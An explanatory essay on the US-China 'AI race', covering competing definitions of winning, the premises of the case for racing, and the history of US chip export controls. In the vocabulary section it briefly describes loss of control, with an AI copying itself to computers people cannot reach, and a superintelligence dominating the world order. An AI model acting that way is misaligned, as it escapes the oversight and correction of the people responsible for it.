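# The "AI race" between the United States and China, and the argument that America must win it

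## What does it mean to say that the US and China are in an AI race?

The "AI race" usually refers to the competition between the United States and China to develop artificial intelligence and gain an advantage from it in trade, war and diplomacy. Many people who use the term go further and adopt a "race framing", in which one side wins and the other loses, and they usually add that America must win. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and compared the contest to the space race, as the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real*.

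The race framing came under open dispute in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow its development so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. This approach, called pacing, means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development, for example by holding back a finished model for three more months of testing. When a reporter asked President Trump about it the next day, he answered that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*), but he did not say what there was to win.

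### The vocabulary

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on the competition with China. Training and running such models requires compute, the computing power of specialised chips such as Nvidia's. American companies design the best of these chips, which gives Washington leverage over China, and US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to Chinese buyers.

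Chinese companies can partly make up for scarce chips through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to gain some of its ability cheaply. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 16 million exchanges for this purpose. Companies also learn from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. The Chinese company DeepSeek built small versions of its R1 model on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Diffusion is the spread of AI use through an economy, an army or the world market, as when a hospital starts using AI to read its scans.

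Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI at least as able as skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work, so that one system could draft a contract, plan an experiment and debug a program. Superintelligence would far exceed human ability in nearly all fields. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the gap might be as large as the one between people and frogs or fieldmice. AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the research better. Rendall and colleagues think the coding agents that AI engineers now rely on are arguably an early stage of this process.

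A country that developed superintelligence first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. For example, it might use cyberattacks to cripple their military command systems. It might also suffer loss of control, meaning that people could no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, for instance because the system had copied itself to computers they couldn't reach.

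### Three contests under one name

In 2025 Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told a House committee that America was in two AI races with China. The first was for commercial dominance, by which he meant an economic, military and geopolitical edge. He saw this as a familiar kind of great-power competition, and he wanted America to win it by guarding its technology, cutting bureaucracy and selling American AI abroad before other countries had to choose Beijing's. The second was towards superintelligence. He saw humanity competing in it "against time and our own creation", and said it "cannot be won – only survived". He suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing about this second race, and possibly a treaty if verification proved workable.

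Beall's commercial race combines markets with military strength. It helps to separate the two, because a country may sell AI to half the world while its own army is slow to use it. This gives three contests: one for markets and influence, one for military strength, and one to reach superintelligence first.

Others draw finer distinctions. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races. They give the United States a lead, perhaps a narrow one, in the race to AGI, and a much less secure position in bringing AI into its security agencies, its economy and the world's technology infrastructure. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which they want both countries to avoid. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees one race between the superpowers and another between a handful of companies. This distinction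 makes it harder to blame China for the speed of development, since American companies would still compete with each other if China dropped out.

### What would count as winning

Governments and companies are racing without a clear vision of what winning looks like, according to a summary of Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*. Some individual speakers do have a clear vision, but they disagree with one another about what winning means.

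David Sacks, as Trump's adviser on AI, measured victory by market share. MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions* reports that he said in June 2025 that if American technology made up, say, 80 percent of global compute in five years, "that means that we won". A month later, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*, he spoke of American companies having 80 percent of the AI market and said that the same share for China's Huawei would mean America had gone badly wrong.

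For the armed forces, winning means superiority over any enemy. Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). For Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, winning means reaching superintelligence first, and he argued in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that America must do so.

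These goals can require conflicting policies. A government that wants the world to run on American technology has reason to sell chips widely, and Sacks criticised a Biden-era rule that would have curbed chip exports. But one that expects superintelligence soon has reason to keep as much compute as it can at home. Sacks asked for both market share and a large compute lead over China.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a different finish line in December. If there is a race, he wrote in *The AI Race America Needs to Win* (2026), its finish line must be "creating economic opportunity for all Americans". In September he had introduced a bill that would make the companies gaining most from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities (Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). Kelly still uses the word "race", but his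 version has no opponent, because America could reach his finish line whatever happened in China, and China could reach one of its own.

Klaassen and McDonald (2026) also see the United States as racing China, but they define the race as one to adopt AI. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, an essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, they argue that power will go to the country that uses AI throughout its economy, and that slightly better models matter far less. They think China may be years ahead by that measure. It deploys more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, and it has 18 fully automated port terminals with 27 more under construction. Its people are also more willing to accept AI. In a 2025 survey, 72 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted it, compared with 32 percent in the United States and other Western democracies. Klaassen and McDonald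 therefore conclude that testing, worker protection and open governance would speed American adoption by earning trust.

The essay's argument about trust is more convincing than its comparison of the two countries. The robots and port cranes it cites show automation, much of which doesn't need a frontier model. It reports that 40 percent of Western firms have adopted AI but gives no equivalent figure for China. Its thesis also assumes that models near the frontier will remain good enough for most purposes, which someone who expects superintelligence within a few years would not accept.

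### A race, an arms race or ordinary competition

Three questions help to tell these apart. Is there a finish line? Is the contest zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain always equals the other's loss, as with seats in a parliament of fixed size? Does it matter who comes second?

| | Finish line | Zero-sum | Coming second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race for a single prize | Yes | Yes, as to the prize | The runner-up misses the prize |
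| Arms race | None, though war, exhaustion or a treaty can end it | In relative strength, yes; both sides can still end up poorer and less safe | Tolerable if the second side can still deter the first |
| Economic competition | None | No, both can grow richer | Often profitable |

The contest for markets seems to fit the bottom row. Arbel and Tokson note that AI products have few of the network effects that lock customers in, and that users switch between models based on cost and convenience. Sacks's measure, market share, hides this. Shares always add up to 100 percent, so any competition looks zero-sum by that measure, even when both countries' sales are growing.

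The military contest fits the middle row. Only the contest for superintelligence could fit the top row, and the fact that people are hurrying doesn't settle whether it does. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, illustrates this with chess champions who play hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but the event isn't a chess tournament and their strategy is a mistake. Similarly, companies and governments may build AI as fast as they can when speed does not serve even their selfish interests. The title refers to rival cities that drag wooden horses through their own gates because each fears another will get its horse in first, though none knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

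Game theorists have two models that might describe each country's incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to joint defection. The countries are in one if each gains by skipping safety tests whether or not the other runs them. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side does best by showing restraint if it expects the other to do the same. Each country would then rather test, and skips the tests only because it fears its rival will skip them. Mutual reassurance can solve a trust dilemma, but a prisoner's dilemma requires a change in the payoffs, such as penalties.

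### Is there a finish line?

The space race ended when Americans landed on the Moon, but Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no such endpoint, because capabilities accumulate step by step and rivals copy each step. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. The release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leaders have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, but those leads depend on factories and on skills that can't be downloaded. They conclude that a lasting victory in military AI would require America to disable China permanently, by conquest, by destroying its capacity for AI research, or by a credible threat of annihilation. They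 want politicians who have that in mind to say so openly.

Some who want America to stay ahead share the objection. Anthropic hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months but warns that the word "race" falsely suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) compares the competition to a marathon and argues that America should stop treating it as a 100-metre dash.

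The usual reply to the objection that rivals will copy any advance is that superintelligence is different. Aschenbrenner argues that it is not "just any other technology", comparable with stealth or hypersonic missiles, and expects whoever leads on it to have a decisive military advantage. On this view, rivals will still copy it, but too late. The size of the lead depends on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Suppose China trails by six months. If AI capability (on some agreed measure) doubles once a year, America is ahead by a factor of 1.4. If it doubles every month, the factor is 64.

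Arbel and Tokson doubt that growth of the second kind would last, because technologies usually meet diminishing returns, and chips, factories and electricity would limit self-improving AI. They expect competitors to catch up soon after the competitors' own systems start improving themselves. But a follower that doubles at the same rate as the leader stays 64 times behind, so competitors would catch up only if the leader slowed down first. Arbel and Tokson's prediction therefore depends on diminishing returns, and their evidence for those comes mostly from experience with more ordinary technologies.

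A country with even a very large lead in AI must turn it into power before its rival catches up. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by Sam Roggeveen in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. Unless the advantage is decisive at once, he thinks America may lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Roggeveen replies that getting the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, but that it is less clear whether coming second, or even fourth, made much difference in the Cold War. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington security think tank CNAS, also finds that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to use it for tasks that produce wealth or military strength, at a bearable price.

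It is also possible that no country wins. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence beyond human control could itself dominate the international order. So the reply to the objection works only if self-improvement is fast, the leader can exploit it in time, and the system stays under its makers' control. Hurrying may help with the timing, but it makes the system harder to control.

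### What "at any cost" could mean

People who say America must win the AI race no matter what seldom list what it might have to give up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* sums up the industry's message as America "must win at all costs". Republican congressman Brian Babin's July 2026 op-ed, *Trump sees the China threat* (Babin, 2026), ran under a headline calling for "whatever it takes".

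In the mildest sense, being in an AI race means spending money on data centres, power stations and research. In a stronger sense, it means giving up rules that the country would otherwise want. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that OpenAI has argued that restrictions on the use of copyrighted material would hurt America in the race. Lobbyists have said the same of state AI laws.

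A further step is to accept less safe systems. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, used the Department of War's AI strategy (2026) to tell senior officials that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson take "alignment" to mean the match between AI systems and human aims. Hegseth did not define it, and he was writing about how fast the military adopts AI, not about building superintelligence. Trump's memorandum five months later still required the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

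At its most extreme, "any cost" includes a higher chance of nuclear war or human extinction. A person can accept all the earlier sacrifices and refuse this one. Suppose racing cuts the chance of a Chinese victory by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of a catastrophe by 5 points. Judged by those two effects alone, racing is worthwhile only if a Chinese victory would be more than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe.

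## What is the argument that the US must win?

Few of the people who say that America must win the AI race set out their whole argument. At its strongest, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will decide which countries hold the most economic and military power.
2. A country that loses its lead in AI cannot get it back.
3. China is racing for the same prize as the United States.
4. A Chinese victory would be far worse than an American one.
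5. Restraint at home would cost America its lead.

Conclusion: America must put winning first, ahead of any goal that conflicts with it.

### What each premise adds

The US must win, the argument goes, because AI will decide economic and military power. In *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House asked whether AI could lead to a "second Great Divergence", though it said AI's future impact was uncertain. In the first divergence, industrialisation made Western countries far richer than China and India. If AI turns out to matter about as much as commercial aviation, America should still compete in it, but would have no more reason to give up safety rules for AI than for airliners.

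Even when the stakes are high, a country can often fall behind for a while and still recover. For example, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, but Americans reached the Moon first. If AI is similar, America can hold back a model for three months of testing as long as it stays near the front. Delay is much more dangerous if a country that loses its lead can never regain it. But American models are ahead today, by at least several months on the estimates that Anthropic cites, so if leads were already permanent, China would have lost and America could relax. People who argue that a lost lead can't be regained must therefore mean that leads become permanent at some later point, presumably once AI does most of the research that improves it.

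The argument depends on the premise that China is also trying to build superintelligence. If China mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals and has no plan to build superintelligence, America could slow its own work on superintelligence without China getting there first, though the two countries would still compete for customers. It would be sensible for America to watch for a change in China's plans and stay able to speed up again, but that is a much weaker conclusion than that America must race now.

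If a Chinese victory would be no worse for the world than an American one, Americans might still want to win for their own sake. But Germans and Japanese would have little reason to help them, and a Chinese official could make the same argument with the countries swapped. How much risk is worth taking to win also depends on how much worse a Chinese victory would be. A risk worth taking to prevent a permanent world dictatorship may not be worth taking to stop Chinese companies from setting technical standards.

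Finally, the claim that restraint would make America lose its lead turns the goal of winning into a case against restraint. Someone who rejects this claim can want America both to slow down and to stay ahead. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), a September commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that America can do both if Washington gets serious about securing restraint from Beijing. Restraint can also mean different things. A law that makes companies publish their safety plans takes up some of their employees' time, while a ban on training larger models stops the work itself. Evidence that the ban would make America lose its lead is therefore little evidence that the publication law would.

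A person could accept all five premises and still reject winning at the risk of any harm, because none of the premises covers the harm that racing might do. The argument therefore needs a further claim. One possibility is that nothing racing causes could be as bad as losing. Another is that a country with a big enough lead can be careful, which makes winning compatible with safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both make the second claim.

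### The Wall Street Journal's opinion pages

In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal published *American Exceptionalism Will Win AI*, by the former Republican senator Phil Gramm and Brian Gross. Their central claim is that America can secure its technological lead by preserving and improving the system that produced it: economic freedom, individual initiative, competitive markets and the world's best talent. This claim is about how America can win, so someone who doubts that it must win would need other arguments.

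The Journal published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025) in January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office. Amodei is a technology executive, and Matt Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027, and able to complete tasks that would take people months or years, such as designing new weapons. If America failed to lead, they wrote, another country, most likely China, could overtake it economically and militarily. They also wanted free societies to set the norms for using AI, which they thought would be impossible if totalitarian governments pioneered it.

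They were more cautious about claiming that a lost lead would be permanent. They argued that whoever advanced most in the next four years would be "in a much stronger position in the decades that follow", because gains in AI would probably compound. This is a good reason to want a lead, but it doesn't rule out catching up after losing it.

Amodei and Pottinger also didn't assume that restraint at home would make America lose its lead. They welcomed Trump's plans to cut regulation and build data centres faster, but they also wanted the government to assess AI systems for threats to national security. Most of the restraint they proposed was on China, through export controls on chips. So when Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, he didn't have to take back the op-ed's main argument, though he needed some reason to think that China would not use the time to catch up.

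### A lead that cannot be recovered

Marc Thiessen made a much less cautious version of the argument that same September in a Washington Post column, *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026). He wrote that the "real AI threat to humanity" was that Americans would panic, slow AI development and lose to China. He relied on Chris Brose, president of Anduril, which makes autonomous and AI-driven military systems.

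Thiessen wrote that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, America could have closed the gap by building missiles faster. Brose argues that AI is different because, with recursive self-improvement, China's models would improve faster than America's if China pulled ahead. Brose wants people to be "as careful about it as humanly possible", but adds that "we cannot slow down".

Brose may be right that the leader would stay ahead, but a lasting lead wouldn't by itself make the other side's defeat permanent. If both countries' AI improved along the same path, America would still reach each level of ability, only later. America would lose for good only if China used its lead to stop American progress, for example by wrecking American data centres, or to gain something America could never take back.

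Other writers state the premise with varying confidence. In the Washington Examiner's *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate*, J. Michael Waller warned that falling behind "may mean never catching up". *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*, an op-ed in the same publication, states without qualification that "there is no second place". It was a reply to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, who had told CNN that it "does not matter" which country gets there first. Brose and Huang both have commercial interests, since Brose's company supplies weapons and Huang's supplies chips.

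A bipartisan op-ed for Fox News presented the contest as entirely zero-sum: winning would bring America millions of well-paid jobs and new exports, while losing would mean "ceding it all to China". But by the op-ed's own figures, Chinese models already had 80 to 90 percent of American models' capabilities at much lower cost. Such a small gap suggests that the country in second place can still benefit substantially, at least in the market.

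### "Whatever it takes"

Babin repeated Trump's phrase "whatever it takes" and called him "absolutely right". Babin's own proposals were much milder. His bill would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidelines for preparing government data so developers could train AI on it more easily. He also praised a package of ten bills, one of which would give researchers more access to powerful computers. America would sacrifice very little by passing these bills. Babin does oppose "new obstacles in front of American innovators", but he doesn't name one or estimate its effect.

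Steve Forbes, also writing for Fox News, argued that too much federal micromanagement would "hand Beijing a gift" and that fifty sets of state rules would fracture American leadership. He was objecting to paperwork and conflicting laws, whereas Thiessen opposed a freeze on AI development like the nuclear weapons freeze that activists once proposed. A reader could agree with Thiessen about the freeze and still want state laws on AI.

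In *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*, Laffin (2026) comes closer to meaning "whatever it takes" literally. According to the summary of this Washington Examiner column, regulating AI would require a shared morality that America no longer has, so the realistic path is to "beat China and pray that catastrophes are small". This replaces the premise that restraint would sacrifice too much with the claim that restraint is impossible, so on this view America gives up nothing by racing.

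### Andreessen's argument for building freely

In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would achieve global dominance in it and the West would not. He expected Beijing to spread its AI abroad through the 5G networks it powers, its foreign loans, and apps such as TikTok. He wanted American and Western AI to achieve "absolute global dominance", a goal he summed up as "We win, they lose" (Fortune, 2023).

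Andreessen wanted large and small companies to build AI aggressively, without government interference, and open-source AI to spread freely, according to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*. He also opposed letting big companies use mistaken claims about AI risk to win protection from competitors. His view was much the same in June 2026, when he told Navin Girishankar of CSIS, another Washington think tank, that many of the biggest barriers to progress were regulation, policy choices and infrastructure (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026).

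This programme would also help the companies Andreessen wants America to beat, because anyone can use open-source AI. DeepSeek, for example, has used Meta's Llama. A supporter could reply that it is better for the world, including China, to build on American models than on Chinese ones. But this reply works only if the race is for markets and influence. Giving a rival the parameters of one's best model is hard to defend if the race is for superintelligence.

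### Aschenbrenner's argument for a safe lead

The fullest statement of the argument is Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, published in June 2024. He illustrated the value of a technological lead with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed Iraq's army, the world's fourth-largest, in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Even a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI improved itself fast enough.

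China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner had to argue that superintelligence could also defeat a nuclear deterrent. He suggested that better sensors could find the quietest submarines, and that millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces before it could fire. Neither capability exists, and an attacker that missed a single submarine could lose several cities. This weakens his case for complete military dominance, though a country could gain a great deal of power without being able to defeat a nuclear deterrent.

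Aschenbrenner's account of why China must not win is stronger. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police who might refuse an order, and a robot army would remove that check. One leader could then hold power permanently. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, and he favours democracy because it lets people experiment and correct their mistakes. His argument therefore depends only on Americans remaining able to change their values, not on those values being right. A president with a perfectly obedient robot army would threaten that ability too.

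In 2024 Aschenbrenner did not think China was racing yet. He rated its models as at best comparable to those of America's second-tier labs, and wrote about what would happen "once the CCP wakes up to AGI". He expected China to compete by building more power stations and stealing American algorithms. He noted that in the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as America had in total.

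He also thought that a safety treaty was "fanciful". He argued that governments that feared superintelligence would also see how much they could gain by getting it first, so each would be tempted to break the treaty. He instead wanted democracies to build a healthy lead and "cash in" some of it when the danger was greatest, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, his term for rapid recursive self-improvement. A two-year lead would give them time to spare, but a two-month lead would not.

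The argument therefore supports putting winning first only until America is far enough ahead to slow down, and then slowing down. But any government that had raced this far out of fear of China would find it hard to give up six months of its lead, especially if it couldn't tell how far behind China was.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic made a similar case for a safe lead in its May 2026 essay *2028*, which described two scenarios for that year. In one, America has the lead that Anthropic hopes for, China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 to match what American labs release, and democracies use the time to set rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, the Chinese state puts AI to use faster than America does, and Chinese companies sell cheap, adequate AI to much of the world.

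Anthropic thinks the difference depends mostly on compute. With more chips, a lab can run more experiments and find better algorithms, which let it do more with each chip. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It thinks Chinese labs stay close by smuggling chips, distilling American models, and renting American chips in other countries, which they can do because US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Anthropic wants the US government to stop all three, and to promote exports of American AI to everyone else.

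The essay's lesson about caution is nearly the opposite of Thiessen's. Anthropic worries that in a close race companies will skip safety tests and governments will avoid making rules. It argues that a long lead would ease that pressure and give America more influence over AI safety in China. Anthropic's scenarios illustrate this view but provide little support for it. They differ in chip supply, distillation and adoption all at once, so they don't show how much of the American lead depends on each.

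Anthropic would also profit from its own advice, since Chinese labs copy and undercut its models. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, made this complaint in The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*. He agrees that America must beat China, but thinks Anthropic has misunderstood the threat. He argues that most businesses don't need the best model, and that one with 80 percent of the ability at 20 percent of the price will win more customers. He expects China to win by flooding the world with such models, and says export controls can slow China for a while but can't make other countries choose American AI.

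Leamer is persuasive about price, but less fair about what Anthropic proposes. He accuses it of wanting extensive safety regulation before confronting China, and of having no plan to spread American technology. Anthropic has lobbied for safety rules elsewhere, but none of the three policies listed in the *2028* essay is a domestic safety rule, and one is to promote American exports.

### One race, three programmes

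Writers who agree that America must win want it to do quite different things.

| Programme | Some of its supporters | What they expect to decide the race |
|---|---|---|
| Less regulation and more exports | White House, Andreessen, Leamer | Whose technology the world uses |
| Tight chip controls | Amodei and Pottinger, Anthropic | Who has the most compute |
| A state crash programme | A congressional advisory commission | Who reaches AGI first |

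The programmes overlap in places. Anthropic wants exports too, and Leamer would stop chip smuggling. But accepting all five premises doesn't settle whether America should sell chips to China, publish its best models or put its AI companies under government control.

The first two groups disagree most sharply about chips. Pottinger told a House committee in January 2026 that China's shortage of advanced chips was "the central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking America (Pottinger, 2026). David Feith told a Senate committee in June that compute was likely to be the decisive factor (Feith, 2026). Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wants America to "never send" its AI chips to China (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). On the other side, American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* warns against heavy-handed attempts to slow China and predicts that the competition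 will depend largely on who can innovate and spread AI fastest. Leamer adds that controls may push China to build its own chip industry.

Amodei and Pottinger had answered part of this objection in 2025. They argued that other countries would not switch to Chinese chips, because American ones were better and China couldn't make enough even for itself. They also cited a prediction by the head of ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, that the restrictions would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West in advanced chipmaking. If he is right, the controls could work for long enough to matter if superintelligence comes soon. They look less attractive if the contest is for customers and lasts for decades, since China would have time to build its own industry.

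There is a similar conflict over secrecy. Andreessen wants open-source AI to spread freely, while Aschenbrenner wants American labs to lock down their algorithms and models. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes every American frontier lab as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" and calls for much better security. Open publication would give away what that security is meant to protect.

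A crash programme would go against the deregulators' approach. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* recounts that in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI before China. Aschenbrenner had made the same comparison in *IV. The Project*. He pointed out that officials had dismissed the atomic bomb as remote until most scientists came to believe in it, and he expected a similar change of mind about superintelligence.

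Such a project might well speed up AI development. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that just pooling the country's compute under one organisation would bring larger training runs forward by about a year. By the end of 2027, a national project with more money could carry out a training run of the size Epoch had previously considered for the end of the decade, at a smaller yearly share of GDP than NASA received during the Apollo programme. But chips used in a government project can't also serve customers in Brazil or Indonesia, and one state-run lab would replace much of the competition that Gramm and Gross credit for America's lead.

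An October 2025 op-ed in the Daily Caller argued that the contest with China "is not a race, where moving fastest matters" but a fight in which size matters. It said that China copies whatever America invents and sells it more cheaply, so it advised defending the American market from Chinese products and worrying less about protecting the technology. On that view, both chip controls and a crash programme would put America's effort into a lead that China would soon erase by copying.

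## How did the race with China come to shape US policy, and who gains from it?

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic. They described America as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and the contest as at least as important as the space race.

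Technology companies soon used the same fear against regulation, according to an investigation by Transformer. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that America would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. He had also prepared to say that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to his notes, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025).

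### Denying China the chips

The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, did much to turn the race into government policy. In 2021 it called for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Transformer describes the commission as stacked with industry insiders, and AI companies stood to gain from most of these proposals. But American makers of chipmaking equipment would lose Chinese customers under the export controls.

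In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A WIRED report that Transformer cites traced this policy to a small group that included Jason Matheny, who had worked for Schmidt's commission, and Tarun Chhabra, who became a White House adviser and now works for Anthropic. The idea had Republican roots too, since the first Trump administration had urged the Netherlands to keep its most advanced chipmaking machines from China.

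A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of Biden's officials came to fear that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission took this fear furthest in November 2024, when it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program". Biden's controls were meant to hold China back, and this programme would also have used the state to push America forward. American physicists started work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one, but Germany never came close. Anyone who proposes a similar programme now therefore needs good evidence that China has one.

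### From denial to export

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But China already had binding AI rules when DeepSeek narrowed the gap with American companies. As Abiri describes, rules from 2023 required algorithm filings and security assessments, although Beijing had dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft.

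The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by stating that America was in a race for global dominance in AI. It called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, pressure on states not to pass AI laws, more government purchases of AI, and wide adoption of American technology abroad. At an AI conference in Shanghai that month, a Chinese participant said the opening line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

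The race framing could justify first withholding chips from China and then selling them, because it doesn't define what winning means. Biden's officials feared losing a race to AGI, so they saw every advanced chip sold to China as help for a rival's next model. Several of Trump's advisers rejected that premise. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the belief that AGI was close harmful and "effectively proven wrong". They judged success by market share instead, and by that measure a Chinese company that buys Nvidia's chips is a customer won from Huawei. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own.

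Even so, policy changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to meet US export limits, but it let sales resume three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). In December Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-best AI chip, in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government (Reuters, *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, 2025). He promised this would "keep America's lead in AI", according to The Express Tribune (2025).

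Six days earlier, Chhabra had told a Senate subcommittee that keeping the lead required the opposite. In his written testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he said the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and manufacturers produced probably a hundred times as many. He called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor under American control that could let China close the gap. If AI kept improving at its current pace, he said, people would come to see looser chip controls as a mistake on the scale of admitting China to the World Trade Organization.

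Chhabra also answered the argument about market share. He wanted to export American models running on American chips in American data centres. If Alibaba runs its own model on Nvidia chips and sells the service in Indonesia, Alibaba gets the Indonesian customers, even though Nvidia supplied the chips. He expected Beijing to buy American chips only until Chinese factories could replace them.

This is a good objection to counting every chip sale as a victory, but it doesn't settle whether to allow the sales. Each order that goes to Nvidia is one that Huawei doesn't get, and chipmakers need orders to pay for better factories. The case for exports depends on how much those lost orders slow Huawei down. Beijing can limit the effect by telling Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and Reuters reported that Beijing had already told them not to use American technology.

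The government's rule was a compromise between the two positions. Until January 2026 the Commerce Department normally refused licences to export such chips to China. It now decides case by case, under conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An exporter must show that the sale won't delay any American customer's order, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Total shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of total shipments to American customers, so China could receive up to a third of the two countries' combined supply. The bureau justified the change by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and Chhabra opposed it on the same grounds.

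### Chip policy in late 2026

The H200 decision had little immediate effect. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing's instruction to avoid American technology may be part of the reason.

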